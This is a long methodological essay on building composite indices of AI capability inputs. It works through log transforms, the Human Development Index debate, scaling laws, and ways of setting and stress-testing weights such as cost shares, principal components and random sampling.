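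The problem is worst for a country that starts with no chips. If it acquires its first 10,000, the index rises by 0.006 points with chips measured in millions, or by 5.3 points with chips counted one by one. Economists have made this mistake in published work. In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth (2022) recalculated results from papers in the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transform to estimate the effects of policies. In half of the papers they replicated, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in a switch from dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100 percent. They also proved that every function that accepts zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values has this problem. A percentage change from zero is undefined, so the size of the effect of moving away from zero depends on the units. One remedy they discuss is to choose that size explicitly. The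 designer of an AI index would state how many doublings a country's first chips should count for, and justify the number.

Official statistics use the same fix. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) measures inequality in schooling within a country as one minus the geometric mean of years of schooling divided by the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average). The geometric mean is the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ values, so a single person with no schooling would make it zero. To avoid this, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) add one year to everybody's schooling. If one person has no schooling and another has eight years, adding a year to each gives an inequality of 40 percent and adding a month gives 80 percent, though nothing about the two people favours either choice.

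Power functions raise the input to a fixed exponent and accept zero without adjustment. An exponent of one half gives the square root, so quadrupling the input doubles the output. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses this exponent in a model of how long a pause in AI development could hold. For AI models of a given capability, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing devoted to research, so it doubles every year if that computing doubles every six months. The paper assumes the exponent rather than estimating it. Power functions with exponents between 0 and 1 lie between levels and logarithms. An exponent of 1 leaves the input unchanged, and as the exponent $k$ approaches zero, $(x^k - 1)/k$ approaches the natural logarithm of $x$. Units cause no trouble when an analyst studies one quantity by itself, since doubling $x$ always multiplies $x^k$ by $2^k$.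 They do matter in a weighted sum of several inputs, because changing the base of one input rescales its term and so changes its effective weight.

A logarithm rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit, whereas some quantities do. The last row of the table uses a curve that reaches half its maximum at four times the base and then levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits curves of this family to the test scores of language models during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It also fits straight lines against the logarithm of compute. Both fit the scores well over the range of compute used for fitting, but beyond that range the line keeps climbing while the curve bends towards its ceiling. Later measurements were closer to the line for some training runs and benchmarks and closer to the curve for others. A good logarithmic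 fit to past data therefore doesn't let an index designer rule out a ceiling just beyond that data.

### A sum of logarithms is a product

The index is equivalent to a Cobb-Douglas product because of two rules of logarithms: $w \log_2 x = \log_2 x^w$, and $\log_2 x + \log_2 y = \log_2(xy)$. With every base set to 1, applying them in turn gives

$$I = \sum_i w_i \log_2 x_i = \sum_i \log_2 x_i^{w_i} = \log_2 \prod_i x_i^{w_i}.$$

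For A, the product is $8^{0.4} \times 2^{0.2} \times 4^{0.2} \times 2^{0.2} = 2^{2.0} = 4$. For B it is $2^{1.4}$, or about 2.64.

Because the weights sum to 1, each product is a weighted geometric mean of the developer's four inputs. The untransformed scores of 4.8 and 2.8 are the corresponding arithmetic means. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all the inputs are equal. Using logarithms therefore also penalises imbalance between inputs. The geometric mean is 17 percent below the arithmetic mean for A and 6 percent below it for B, whose inputs are more balanced.

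Comparing the index with the product helps show how much of the diminishing return comes from the final logarithm. If A's chips double every nine months, its index rises in a straight line but its product grows by about 45 percent a year. Each further unit of chips still adds less to the product than the one before, because the exponent of 0.4 is below 1. But between A's first doubling and its fourth, the gain per unit falls only about 3.5-fold on the product, compared with eightfold on the index. Publishing the product instead of its logarithm leaves the ranking and weights unchanged, but readers will see accelerating growth instead of steady progress.

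### The Human Development Index

Statisticians and economists have argued for decades about these choices in the Human Development Index (HDI), which UNDP has published since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. UNDP takes the logarithm of income, then rescales each component to run from 0 to 1 between a fixed minimum and maximum. It uses the logarithm on the grounds that each additional dollar does less to expand people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

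UNDP works through the case of Benin, where income in 2023 was $3,806 per person after adjustment for local prices. The minimum is $100 and the maximum $75,000, so the income component is

$$\frac{\ln 3{,}806 - \ln 100}{\ln 75{,}000 - \ln 100} = 0.550.$$

Without logarithms, Benin's income score would be 0.049, near the bottom of the scale. UNDP also caps income at $75,000, a level nine countries exceeded in 2023. Life expectancy and schooling enter the index without logarithms, and Benin scores 0.628 and 0.396 on them.

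Until 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three components. Since then it has taken the geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets the formulas side by side:

$$H_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(I_{\text{health}} + I_{\text{school}} + I_{\text{income}}\right), \qquad H_{\text{new}} = \left(I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{school}} \times I_{\text{income}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

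For Benin, the old formula would give 0.525 and the new one gives 0.515. Under the old formula, a gain of 0.01 in any component raised the index by the same amount, but under the new one it raises the index more when the component is lower. Improving schooling therefore now raises Benin's score more than an equal improvement in health.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, objected to the value that the index's new formula implicitly placed on a longer life. An index that combines income and life expectancy has an implicit exchange rate between them, which is the extra income that would keep the score unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. Ravallion calculated this rate for each country. A year of life was worth about $9,000 of annual income per person in the richest countries, but only $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest. A policy that shortened lives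 in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's score.

The formula shows where such numbers come from. With income $Y$, life expectancy $L$ and UNDP's current limits, the geometric mean values a year of life at

$$\frac{Y \ln(Y/100)}{L - 20}.$$

The Human Development Index scores income on a logarithmic scale and combines its components with a geometric mean. As income approaches the index's minimum, the logarithm approaches zero, and so does the implied dollar value of an extra year of life. Zimbabwe's income in 2010 was barely above the minimum then in force. For Benin, the value of an extra year of life is about $340, or 9 percent of income, compared with about $388 under the arithmetic mean. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries and raised the value of education.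 *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that the index valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return. Ravallion acknowledged that different limits would have made the valuations less sensitive to the new formula.

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, had already answered an earlier version of the argument in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He wrote that the HDI measures capabilities, not welfare, so nobody should read its exchange rates as the value of a life. In his view, they show only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich countries. He defended the geometric mean because the arithmetic mean had let a country make up for any shortfall in health with enough schooling or income, at the same rate however bad the shortfall was. He also thought the practical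 effect was small, since Africa's average fell from 64.1 to 62.3 percent of the world's.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that an exchange rate is the ratio of two marginal weights. A marginal weight is the gain in the index from a small increase in one component, so every composite index has such ratios. UNDP had changed its formula to change how components substitute for one another, so it could not reasonably call the resulting exchange rates irrelevant. He also showed that the geometric mean substantially lowered the scores of countries with low HDIs, many of them in Africa. This is compatible with Rodríguez's figures, because the new formula also lowered the world average.

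Ravallion is right on the main point, because the exchange rates determine which changes count as progress even if Rodríguez denies that they are moral values. Finding a better formula has been harder. Ravallion proposed the economist Satya Chakravarty's generalisation of the old HDI. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates, but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. It traces each fault to a particular axiom and shows how to build an index that avoids both faults. UNDP has kept the geometric mean. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. The logarithm alone would not produce such a slowdown, since income growing at a steady percentage rate raises the income component by the same amount each year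 until it reaches the ceiling.

The four-input index also has exchange rates. One more unit of talent is worth about two units of chips at A's present levels but only a quarter of a unit at B's, an eightfold difference that arises because A has eight times as many chips per person. This seems reasonable, since a researcher with plenty of computing can probably accomplish more than one who has to queue for it. The HDI's exchange rates vary far more. A year of life was worth over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher. This is partly because income passes through two logarithms, one when UNDP rescales it and another implicit in the geometric mean. The four-input formula takes only one logarithm, but a designer who rescaled logged chips between the lowest and highest country and then took a geometric mean would reproduce the problem.

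UNDP has no independent measure of human development against which to check its exchange rates, but researchers can compare an AI index's formula with the performance of actual models.

### Scaling laws

The reason usually given for logarithms in AI is a set of regularities called scaling laws. They describe how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as developers increase the compute, data or size of the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

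$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is compute, $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\left(L(C) - L_\infty\right) = \log A - \alpha \log C.$$

A graph of excess loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Each doubling of compute removes the same percentage of the excess loss.

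Douglas and Verstyuk collect estimates of the exponent, which mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.15. At 0.1, doubling the compute removes about 7 percent of the excess loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times as much compute. Halving it takes about 100 times as much at 0.15 and about a million times as much at 0.05. Compute therefore has to be transformed before the relationship can be plotted usefully.

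A scaling law justifies the index's logarithm of compute if the analyst measures progress as the percentage fall in excess loss, because each doubling of compute cuts excess loss by the same percentage. The logarithm overstates the gains from later doublings if the analyst measures the absolute fall in loss instead. With an exponent of 0.1 and an initial excess loss of 1, the first three doublings reduce the loss by 0.067, 0.062 and 0.058, but the index rises by the same amount each time. The index also keeps rising after the loss has almost reached its floor.

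Other measures of output make the same improvement look much larger. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps, where one mistake means failure. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, so the longest task it completes half the time has about

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

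steps. A model with 90 percent accuracy per step manages about 7 steps, one with 99 percent about 69, and one with 99.9 percent about 693. The second improvement is a tenth the size of the first in percentage points and lengthens the task by a similar factor.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves, but Sinha and colleagues found that real models do worse than it predicts. They gave models a dictionary of numbers and a list of words to look up, and asked for a running total. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though this did not happen to models that reasoned before answering. Larger models still stayed accurate for many more turns, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first step, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. This evidence is suggestive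 at best, because each model family had at most four sizes. It does show that diminishing returns on one scale can coexist with exponential growth on another, which matters because AI capability has no agreed natural scale.

Scaling laws are also less secure than the word "law" implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but calls it an empirical regularity that may break down beyond current experience. It adds that the laws predict technical measures, not usefulness. OpenAI, for example, discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved as the laws predicted. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of fitting too restrictive a curve. Exponents also vary with what a model is learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*,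 on all five benchmarks, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code gave a steeper slope against the logarithm of compute than the comparison training did.

Even a reliable scaling law would cover only part of the index. It supports taking the logarithm of compute and of algorithmic efficiency, because efficiency is by definition a multiplier on compute. Applying it to chips also requires assuming that training compute grows in proportion to the chip stock. It doesn't cover talent or capital. The best available support for taking the logarithm of talent is the two-input function of Douglas and Verstyuk, which has exponents of 0.2 for computing and 0.8 for researchers. The function accounts for between 66 and 93 percent of the variation in each of six measures of AI progress. But each comparison uses only 9 to 26 observations of quantities that rose together for years, and many other smooth,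 rising functions would probably fit about as well. Douglas and Verstyuk consider it notable that their exponent for computing is close to the exponents in scaling laws, but they don't argue that the two must agree. A scaling law describes one kind of model on one task, while their function describes a whole field in which researchers keep replacing the models.

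## Where do the weights come from?

The weights determine how much a doubling of compute counts relative to a doubling of staff. Scaling laws support taking the logarithm of compute, but they don't determine these weights. Each weight is an elasticity, so the ratio of two weights gives the percentage increase in one input that offsets a 1 percent decrease in the other. With weights of 0.4 on chips and 0.2 on talent, a developer with 1 percent fewer chips needs about 2 percent more staff to keep the same index value, regardless of how much it has of either.

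In a Cobb-Douglas product, a weight describes the effect of having slightly more or slightly less of an input. Most readers take it to mean the input's importance. But a developer with no researchers scores zero whether talent has a weight of 0.2 or 0.01, so researchers are indispensable in both cases.

### Weight and influence

A high weight doesn't guarantee that an input has much influence on the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured influence by asking how much less the scores would vary, on average, if one component were the same for everybody. For input $i$ and index $I$, the measure is

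$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\operatorname{E}[I \mid x_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(I)},$$

which is the share of the variance in scores that $x_i$ alone can predict.

Their example is a university dean who grades staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two, and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78 percent of the variance in the totals. Giving all three the same variance doesn't solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of them accounts for 66 percent of the variance and publications for only 23 percent. (The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100.)

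Paruolo and colleagues found the same mismatch in published indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11 percent for school enrolment to 33 percent each for life expectancy and income. But countries that do well on one component tend to do well on all four, so each component accounted for between 78 and 84 percent of the variance, and the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components each had a weight of two sevenths, but one accounted for 67 percent of the variance and the other for 9 percent. They then looked for weights that would give each component its intended influence, but for four of the five indices they tried, no set of positive weights could do so.

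In an index of AI inputs, a component's influence can differ greatly from its weight. If an analyst uses field-wide estimates of algorithmic efficiency, every developer gets the same figure, so efficiency doesn't affect their ranking even with a weight of 0.9. But efficiency can still contribute heavily to the index's growth over time. If it rises tenfold a year, it adds almost as much to the index as the growing stock of chips does, with half the weight of chips.

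Unequal influence can be correct, however. Suppose developers typically differ by two doublings in chips and by one doubling in each of the other inputs, and the inputs are unrelated. With the original weights, chips then account for 84 percent of the variance in the index. If 0.4 is the elasticity of chips, that share is right, because differences in chips do explain most of the differences between developers. A designer who lowered the weight to make the inputs equally influential would get the rate of exchange between inputs wrong.

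### Equal and expert weights

Even equal weights depend on how the designer divides up the list of inputs. With a quarter on each of the four inputs, developer A scores 1.75 and B scores 1.50. If the designer drops capital and puts a third on each of the rest, they tie at 1.67. If the designer instead keeps capital and splits chips into two inputs, one for training and one for serving users, equal weights on all five put 0.4 on chips and 0.2 on each of the others, which are the weights the example started with.

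Many published indices use expert judgement instead. Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, compare the United States with China, and then China's regions with one another, on seven dimensions. They combine expert opinion with data and explain each weight in a sentence. Research and development gets 20 percent, for example, because they see it as the engine of innovation, but they don't show a calculation behind that figure.

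| Dimension | Weight | United States, points | China, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **68.1** | **59.4** |

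Dividing the points by the weights gives each country's score on each dimension, so anyone can try other weights. Under equal weights, the American lead shrinks only from 8.7 points to 7.7. Even the least favourable set of weights between 10 and 20 percent leaves the United States 2.9 points ahead, because it leads on six of the seven dimensions. China would lead if social impact, which covers how widely people use AI, had a weight above 31 percent and the other six weights kept the same proportions to one another.

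The ranking of China's regions is less secure towards the bottom. East China scores 40.0, North China 35.9 and South China 28.4, while the other four score between 8.6 and 10.8. Northeast China ranks sixth of the seven, but it scores much higher on technical performance than the other three lagging regions. Raising the weight of that dimension from 15 to 27 percent would move Northeast China to fourth.

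Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars, and lets users replace the default weights with their own. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* that four senior members of the team behind Stanford's AI Index separately gave each pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and that the default is the median. The four members considered education and responsible AI important, but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries much better than others.

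Stanford's weights are also not elasticities. For each indicator, the tool gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and scales the rest linearly between them, without taking logarithms. In 2023, private investment in AI was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China, the second-highest total. If the lowest country had almost none, China would get about 12 points out of 100. The weight on investment therefore mostly determines how much credit the United States gets for being far ahead.

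With the default weights, the United States scored 70.06 on Stanford's index for 2023, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. Li and Yin also rank the United States first, but its lead is more than three times as large in Stanford's index. This difference probably comes more from the choice of indicators and the scaling than from the slightly different data years. In Stanford's index, only about 9 points separated third place from tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can reorder closely grouped countries.

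Changing the indicators can do the same. India was fourth in that ranking, less than two points behind the United Kingdom. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) added data for 2024 and shortened the list of indicators, and India rose to third. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the list went from 42 indicators to 23, with education, workforce and diversity merged into one talent pillar, which suits India's strengths. The ranks alone can't show how much of the rise came from events in India and how much from the new list.

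### Statistical weights

Principal component analysis computes weights from the data. It rescales the inputs so that they all have the same spread, then finds the weighted sum that varies most from one developer to the next. Inputs that rise and fall together get large weights, and an input that varies independently of the others gets a small one. A designer who uses these weights assumes that whatever the inputs have in common is what the index should measure.

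AI inputs have mostly money in common. Suppose chips, talent and capital have correlations of 0.8 with one another, but only 0.2 with algorithmic efficiency. Principal component analysis then gives the first three a weight of about 0.30 each and efficiency 0.11. Efficiency gets little weight because it doesn't depend much on budgets. Yet an index of AI progress ought to detect a laboratory that makes fast algorithmic progress with little money. Paruolo and colleagues add that such weights are hard to interpret and explain. The Product Market Regulation Index used them at first but later switched to a simpler method.

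Principal components are more useful as a check. The Global Innovation Index ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits it every year. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, found that one component captures 80 percent of the variance in the five groups of innovation inputs, which suggests that the groups measure something in common. The index's designers set the weights separately from that result, giving each indicator 0.5 or 1 so that the indicators in a group have similar influence on its score. This answers the objection of Paruolo and colleagues, but the weights no longer reflect anyone's view of how much one indicator is worth relative to another. The method also doesn't always work, since two of the 78 indicators still explained less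 than 9 percent of the variation in their groups.

The audit also tries giving each economy its own weights, chosen to make that economy look as good as possible, so none can complain that common weights are unfair to it. But without limits on the weights, A would put all its weight on chips and B would put all its weight on talent. Both would get the top score, so the method can't rank the two developers.

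### Cost shares

A developer's budget contains information about elasticities. Suppose a laboratory wants to reach a given level of research effort $R$ as cheaply as possible. It buys inputs $x_i$ at prices $p_i$, and effort follows a Cobb-Douglas function with weights that sum to 1:

$$R = \prod_i x_i^{w_i}.$$

One more unit of input $i$ raises $R$ by $w_i R / x_i$ and costs $p_i$. An extra dollar spent on that input therefore raises $R$ by $w_i R / (p_i x_i)$. At the cheapest mix this gain must be the same for every input, since otherwise the laboratory could get more effort for the same money by moving a dollar from one input to another. Calling the common gain $1/\mu$ gives

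$$\frac{w_i R}{p_i x_i} = \frac{1}{\mu}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_i x_i = \mu\, w_i R.$$

Spending on each input is proportional to its weight. Adding up over all inputs gives total spending of $\mu R$, and each input's share of the budget is

$$S_i = \frac{p_i x_i}{\sum_j p_j x_j} = w_i.$$

Suppose the weights are two thirds for computing and one third for staff, but a laboratory splits a $3 billion budget evenly. Moving $15 million from staff to computing cuts staff by 1 percent and raises computing by 1 percent. The cut in staff lowers effort by about 0.33 percent and the added computing raises it by about 0.67 percent, so effort grows by about a third of a percent with no increase in total spending. The laboratory can keep gaining this way until it spends $2 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff, when its spending shares match the weights.

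Cunningham and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the elasticities can vary with the mix of inputs instead of being fixed as in a Cobb-Douglas function. If research effort has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles it, each input's budget share equals its elasticity at the current mix. They point out that assuming constant returns loses no generality, because research effort has no natural unit. Budgets don't show whether twice the effort produces twice the progress.

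This justifies the measure that Cunningham and colleagues use for the growth of research effort. Budget shares can stand in for the weights, so effort grows at the spending-weighted average of the inputs' growth rates:

$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i.$$

Suppose a laboratory spends 60 percent of its research budget on computing for experiments, 30 percent on staff and 10 percent on running AI models that do research. In one year, computing triples, staff doubles and the use of AI models grows tenfold. Weighted by budget share, research effort grows by $0.6 \times 1.58 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3.32 = 1.58$ doublings, or about threefold. Equal weights would have given almost fourfold growth, because they raise the weight of the fastest-growing item from 10 percent to a third.

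Cost shares can give weights only to things that a developer buys, such as chips and talent. Capital is the money itself, so it gets no weight, which is another reason to leave it out. Algorithmic efficiency gets no weight either, so someone still has to decide how to combine it with the measure of chips and talent.

The rule also fails when a developer can't buy as much of an input as it wants. If the laboratory wants $2 billion of computing but can get only $1 billion, and still pays its staff $1 billion, computing makes up half of its spending but has an elasticity of two thirds. The rule therefore gives chips too little weight when they are in short supply.

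A buyer's market power has a similar effect. If a laboratory is so large that its own orders push up the price of chips, it will stop buying earlier, because each extra chip makes all the others more expensive. Its spending on chips then understates their elasticity. A high price set by a dominant chip supplier doesn't break the rule, because the laboratory still compares what a dollar buys when spent on each input.

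Computing's share of a laboratory's costs is hard to measure because chips last for years and their prices change quickly. A laboratory that buys $4 billion of processors and pays its staff $1 billion appears to spend 80 percent on computing. If the processors last four years, the computing it uses costs roughly $1 billion a year, or half the total. When better chips keep arriving and older ones lose value quickly, the first-year cost is higher than an even split implies, and estimating it takes some guesswork. Rented computing avoids this problem unless the laboratory signed a long contract at an old price.

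Laboratories can also misjudge what they need. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even then, budget shares show what a laboratory believes about its inputs. Those beliefs are useful evidence because managers know more than outsiders, but the managers may all share the same mistaken belief.

The fixed weights are the weakest assumption for AI at present. If a Cobb-Douglas function held exactly, a cost-minimising laboratory would keep the same budget shares even when prices changed. But Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started below 1 percent. Either the elasticities are changing quickly or OpenAI was far from its best mix at the start. An analyst who uses cost shares should therefore update them every year, for instance by averaging the shares at the start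 and end of each period.

### Regression and industry accounts

Of these methods, only regression bases the weights on evidence of what the inputs achieved. The analyst takes the logarithm of some output, such as a benchmark score or the number of patents, and finds the weighted sum of logged inputs that fits it most closely.

AI inputs have grown together for so long that their separate effects are hard to estimate from the data. Suppose chips double every year, staff doubles every two years, and output rises by half a doubling a year. Weights of 0.4 on chips and 0.2 on staff fit this history perfectly, as do weights of 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.5 and 0. If the chip supply then stopped growing, the three sets of weights would predict yearly output growth of 0.1, 0.3 and 0 doublings.

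Economists have known since the 1940s about a second problem, which more data would not remove. Managers who see a promising new idea hire people and buy equipment to exploit it. Inputs and output then rise together because of the idea, but the regression attributes the whole increase in output to the inputs. AI adds a further feedback loop because better models also speed up research.

Douglas and Verstyuk cite this as their reason for not estimating elasticities by regression. They take them from US industry accounts and then check the resulting function against six measures of AI progress. Their function is

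$$Y_t = A_t\, K_t^{0.2}\, L_t^{0.8},$$

where $Y_t$ is the output in year $t$, $K_t$ the stock of computing power, $L_t$ the number of workers and $A_t$ everything else that affects productivity. The computing stock is the one they built from US investment figures, and the number of workers comes from census data on computer scientists and systems analysts.

The exponents come from applying the cost-share argument to a whole industry. In 2017, employee pay made up about 80 percent of value added (sales minus purchases from other industries) in American scientific research and development services. If markets are competitive, labour's elasticity equals its share of value added, which leaves 0.20 for computing. In the US economy as a whole, the share left after pay is about 0.45.

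| Measure of AI output | Observations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents per year | 25 | 93% |
| AI papers per year | 26 | 88% |
| Ratings of chess programs | 22 | 79% |
| Index of record results on thousands of machine-learning tests | 14 | 73% |
| Language modelling on one standard test | 9 | 71% |
| Image classification on one standard test | 12 | 66% |

For each output, Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the average level of $A_t$, which moves the predicted line up or down without changing its slope. A close fit is therefore more impressive than if they had chosen the exponents to match. But papers and patents were mostly above the prediction in early years and below it in the last decade, so the predicted line is too steep for them. The measures of machine performance show the reverse, so the same exponents can't be right for both.

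The scale of the output also matters when the slope is fixed in advance. Douglas and Verstyuk divide chess ratings by 400, so that one unit corresponds to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. This is a natural choice, but dividing by 200 would have doubled the slope that the function had to match.

The data have several limitations. The inputs are American, while the papers, patents and test results come from worldwide databases. The worker count includes many people who have nothing to do with AI. The computing stock covers all computers, and AI's share of them has probably grown. Douglas and Verstyuk note that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. They also apply a single year's accounts to five decades.

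They regard 0.2 as an upper limit for computing, because the remainder includes everything that isn't pay, such as the cost of buildings. For today's AI laboratories, though, the method would probably understate computing. Value added excludes services bought from other firms, so the remainder omits the rented computing that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on.

AI developers' budgets imply very different weights. If salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, computing and other costs make up the other two thirds. If computing accounts for all of that, A scores 2.33 and B scores 1.33 on chips and talent alone. With the exponents of Douglas and Verstyuk, A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.8. Both sets of weights come from cost shares, but they rank A and B in opposite order. Training budgets are the better guide for comparing frontier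 laboratories in 2026 because they describe firms that use computing on this scale, unlike an ordinary American research company in 2017. However, the salary estimate covers only model training, not the whole research budget.

### Does the ranking survive other weights?

The table collects A's and B's scores under the weights discussed so far, plus one set that favours algorithms.

| Weights | Chips | Talent | Capital | Efficiency | A | B |
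|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Equal, without capital | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Principal components (invented correlations) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1.89 | 1.40 |
| Training budgets | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Industry accounts | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
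| More weight on algorithms | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

With only two developers, a little algebra covers every possible case. A is two doublings ahead in chips and one ahead in capital, and one doubling behind in both talent and efficiency. Because the weights sum to 1, its lead is

$$2w_{\text{chips}} + w_{\text{capital}} - w_{\text{talent}} - w_{\text{efficiency}} = 3w_{\text{chips}} + 2w_{\text{capital}} - 1.$$

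If the index leaves out capital, A leads whenever chips have a weight above one third. Publishing this break-even weight is more helpful than defending one particular set of weights. It lets readers see that the order is the same whether chips get 0.4 or 0.6, but changes if they get 0.2.

Longer lists of countries and inputs need random sampling. The analyst chooses a range for each weight, draws a value at random from each range, and rescales the values to sum to 1. The analyst then recalculates the scores to get one ranking. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst can report how often each country finished in each place.

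Lagüera González and colleagues' audit of the Global Innovation Index recalculated the rankings 5,000 times, varying the weights of the five input groups between 10 and 30 percent and those of the two output groups between 40 and 60 percent. It also varied the averaging rule and the treatment of missing data. For 85 of the 139 economies, 90 percent of the results fell within a range less than 10 places wide. The range was more than 20 places wide for seven economies, and for Brunei Darussalam, officially 88th, it was 33. Missing data can matter more than the weights in this index. Before 2016, when the index started to require more complete data from each economy, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places.

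The share of draws in which B ranks ahead of A can be calculated exactly. In the next table, each weight starts at its original value and can move up or down by the same maximum amount. The last column assumes that an analyst overestimated A's chips by a factor of two, so A really has 4 units instead of 8.

| How far each weight can move | B ahead, if A has 8 units of chips | B ahead, if A has 4 units |
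|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never | 4% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 20% |
| Any weights at all | 36% | 50% |

The percentages depend on a judgement about the ranges, and they are not the probability that B is really ahead. Sampling treats every weight in a range as equally plausible, including ones that no expert would defend. The set of weights that favours algorithms reverses the order, but it lies at the edge of the 0.2 range, where few draws land. The last column shows why an analyst should vary the data as well as the weights. When weights can move by 0.2, the error in A's chip data raises B's share of wins from 2 to 20 percent.

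## Do the inputs reinforce one another?

Changing the weights leaves another assumption of the index untouched, which is that each input makes its own separate contribution. In a laboratory the inputs work together. Researchers without chips can't test their ideas, and chips without researchers have nothing useful to run. Synergy is the case in which more of one input raises the gain from another. Mathematically, it is a positive cross effect:

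$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} > 0,$$

where $Y$ is the measure of progress and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the amounts of two inputs. For chips and talent, this means that one more chip adds more when a developer has more staff.

### Points and products

Measured in points, the inputs to the four-input index do not reinforce one another. A ninth unit of chips raises developer A's score by 0.07 however many people A employs, because each logarithm in the index contains only one input.

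In the equivalent product, $P = 2^I$, every input multiplies the others. The cross effect is then

$$\frac{\partial^2 P}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{w_i\,w_j\,P}{x_i\,x_j},$$

which is positive whenever the weights are. A's product is 4, and a ninth unit of chips adds 0.19 to it. With twice the staff, A's product would be 4.59 and the same unit would add 0.22, or 15 percent more. The chips raise the product by 4.8 percent in both cases, which is why the gain in points doesn't change.

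The objection that such an index "omits synergies" is therefore correct only if a point stands for a fixed amount of progress. If each point stands for a doubling, the inputs multiply one another, so synergy is included. A better criticism is that this product allows only one pattern of synergy. One percent more chips always raises it by 0.4 percent, whether the developer has ten researchers or ten thousand. Neither reading can represent a staff shortage that makes extra chips nearly useless.

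### Three ways to represent interaction

A designer can keep the logarithms and add a product term for a pair of inputs:

$$I = \sum_i w_i \log_2 x_i + c\,(\log_2 x_{\text{chips}})(\log_2 x_{\text{talent}}).$$

With $c = 0.1$, doubling chips adds 0.4 points, plus 0.1 for each doubling of talent above the base. The total is 0.5 points for A and 0.6 for B, which has more staff. A's score becomes 2.3 and B's becomes 1.6.

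With this term, halving the base value for talent widens the gap between A and B from 0.7 to 0.9, although nothing about either developer has changed. The term also adds 0.1 to the score of a developer with half the base amount of both chips and talent, because the product of two negative logarithms is positive. Four inputs form six pairs, so including a product term for every pair requires estimating six more coefficients from data that are barely enough to estimate the four weights separately.

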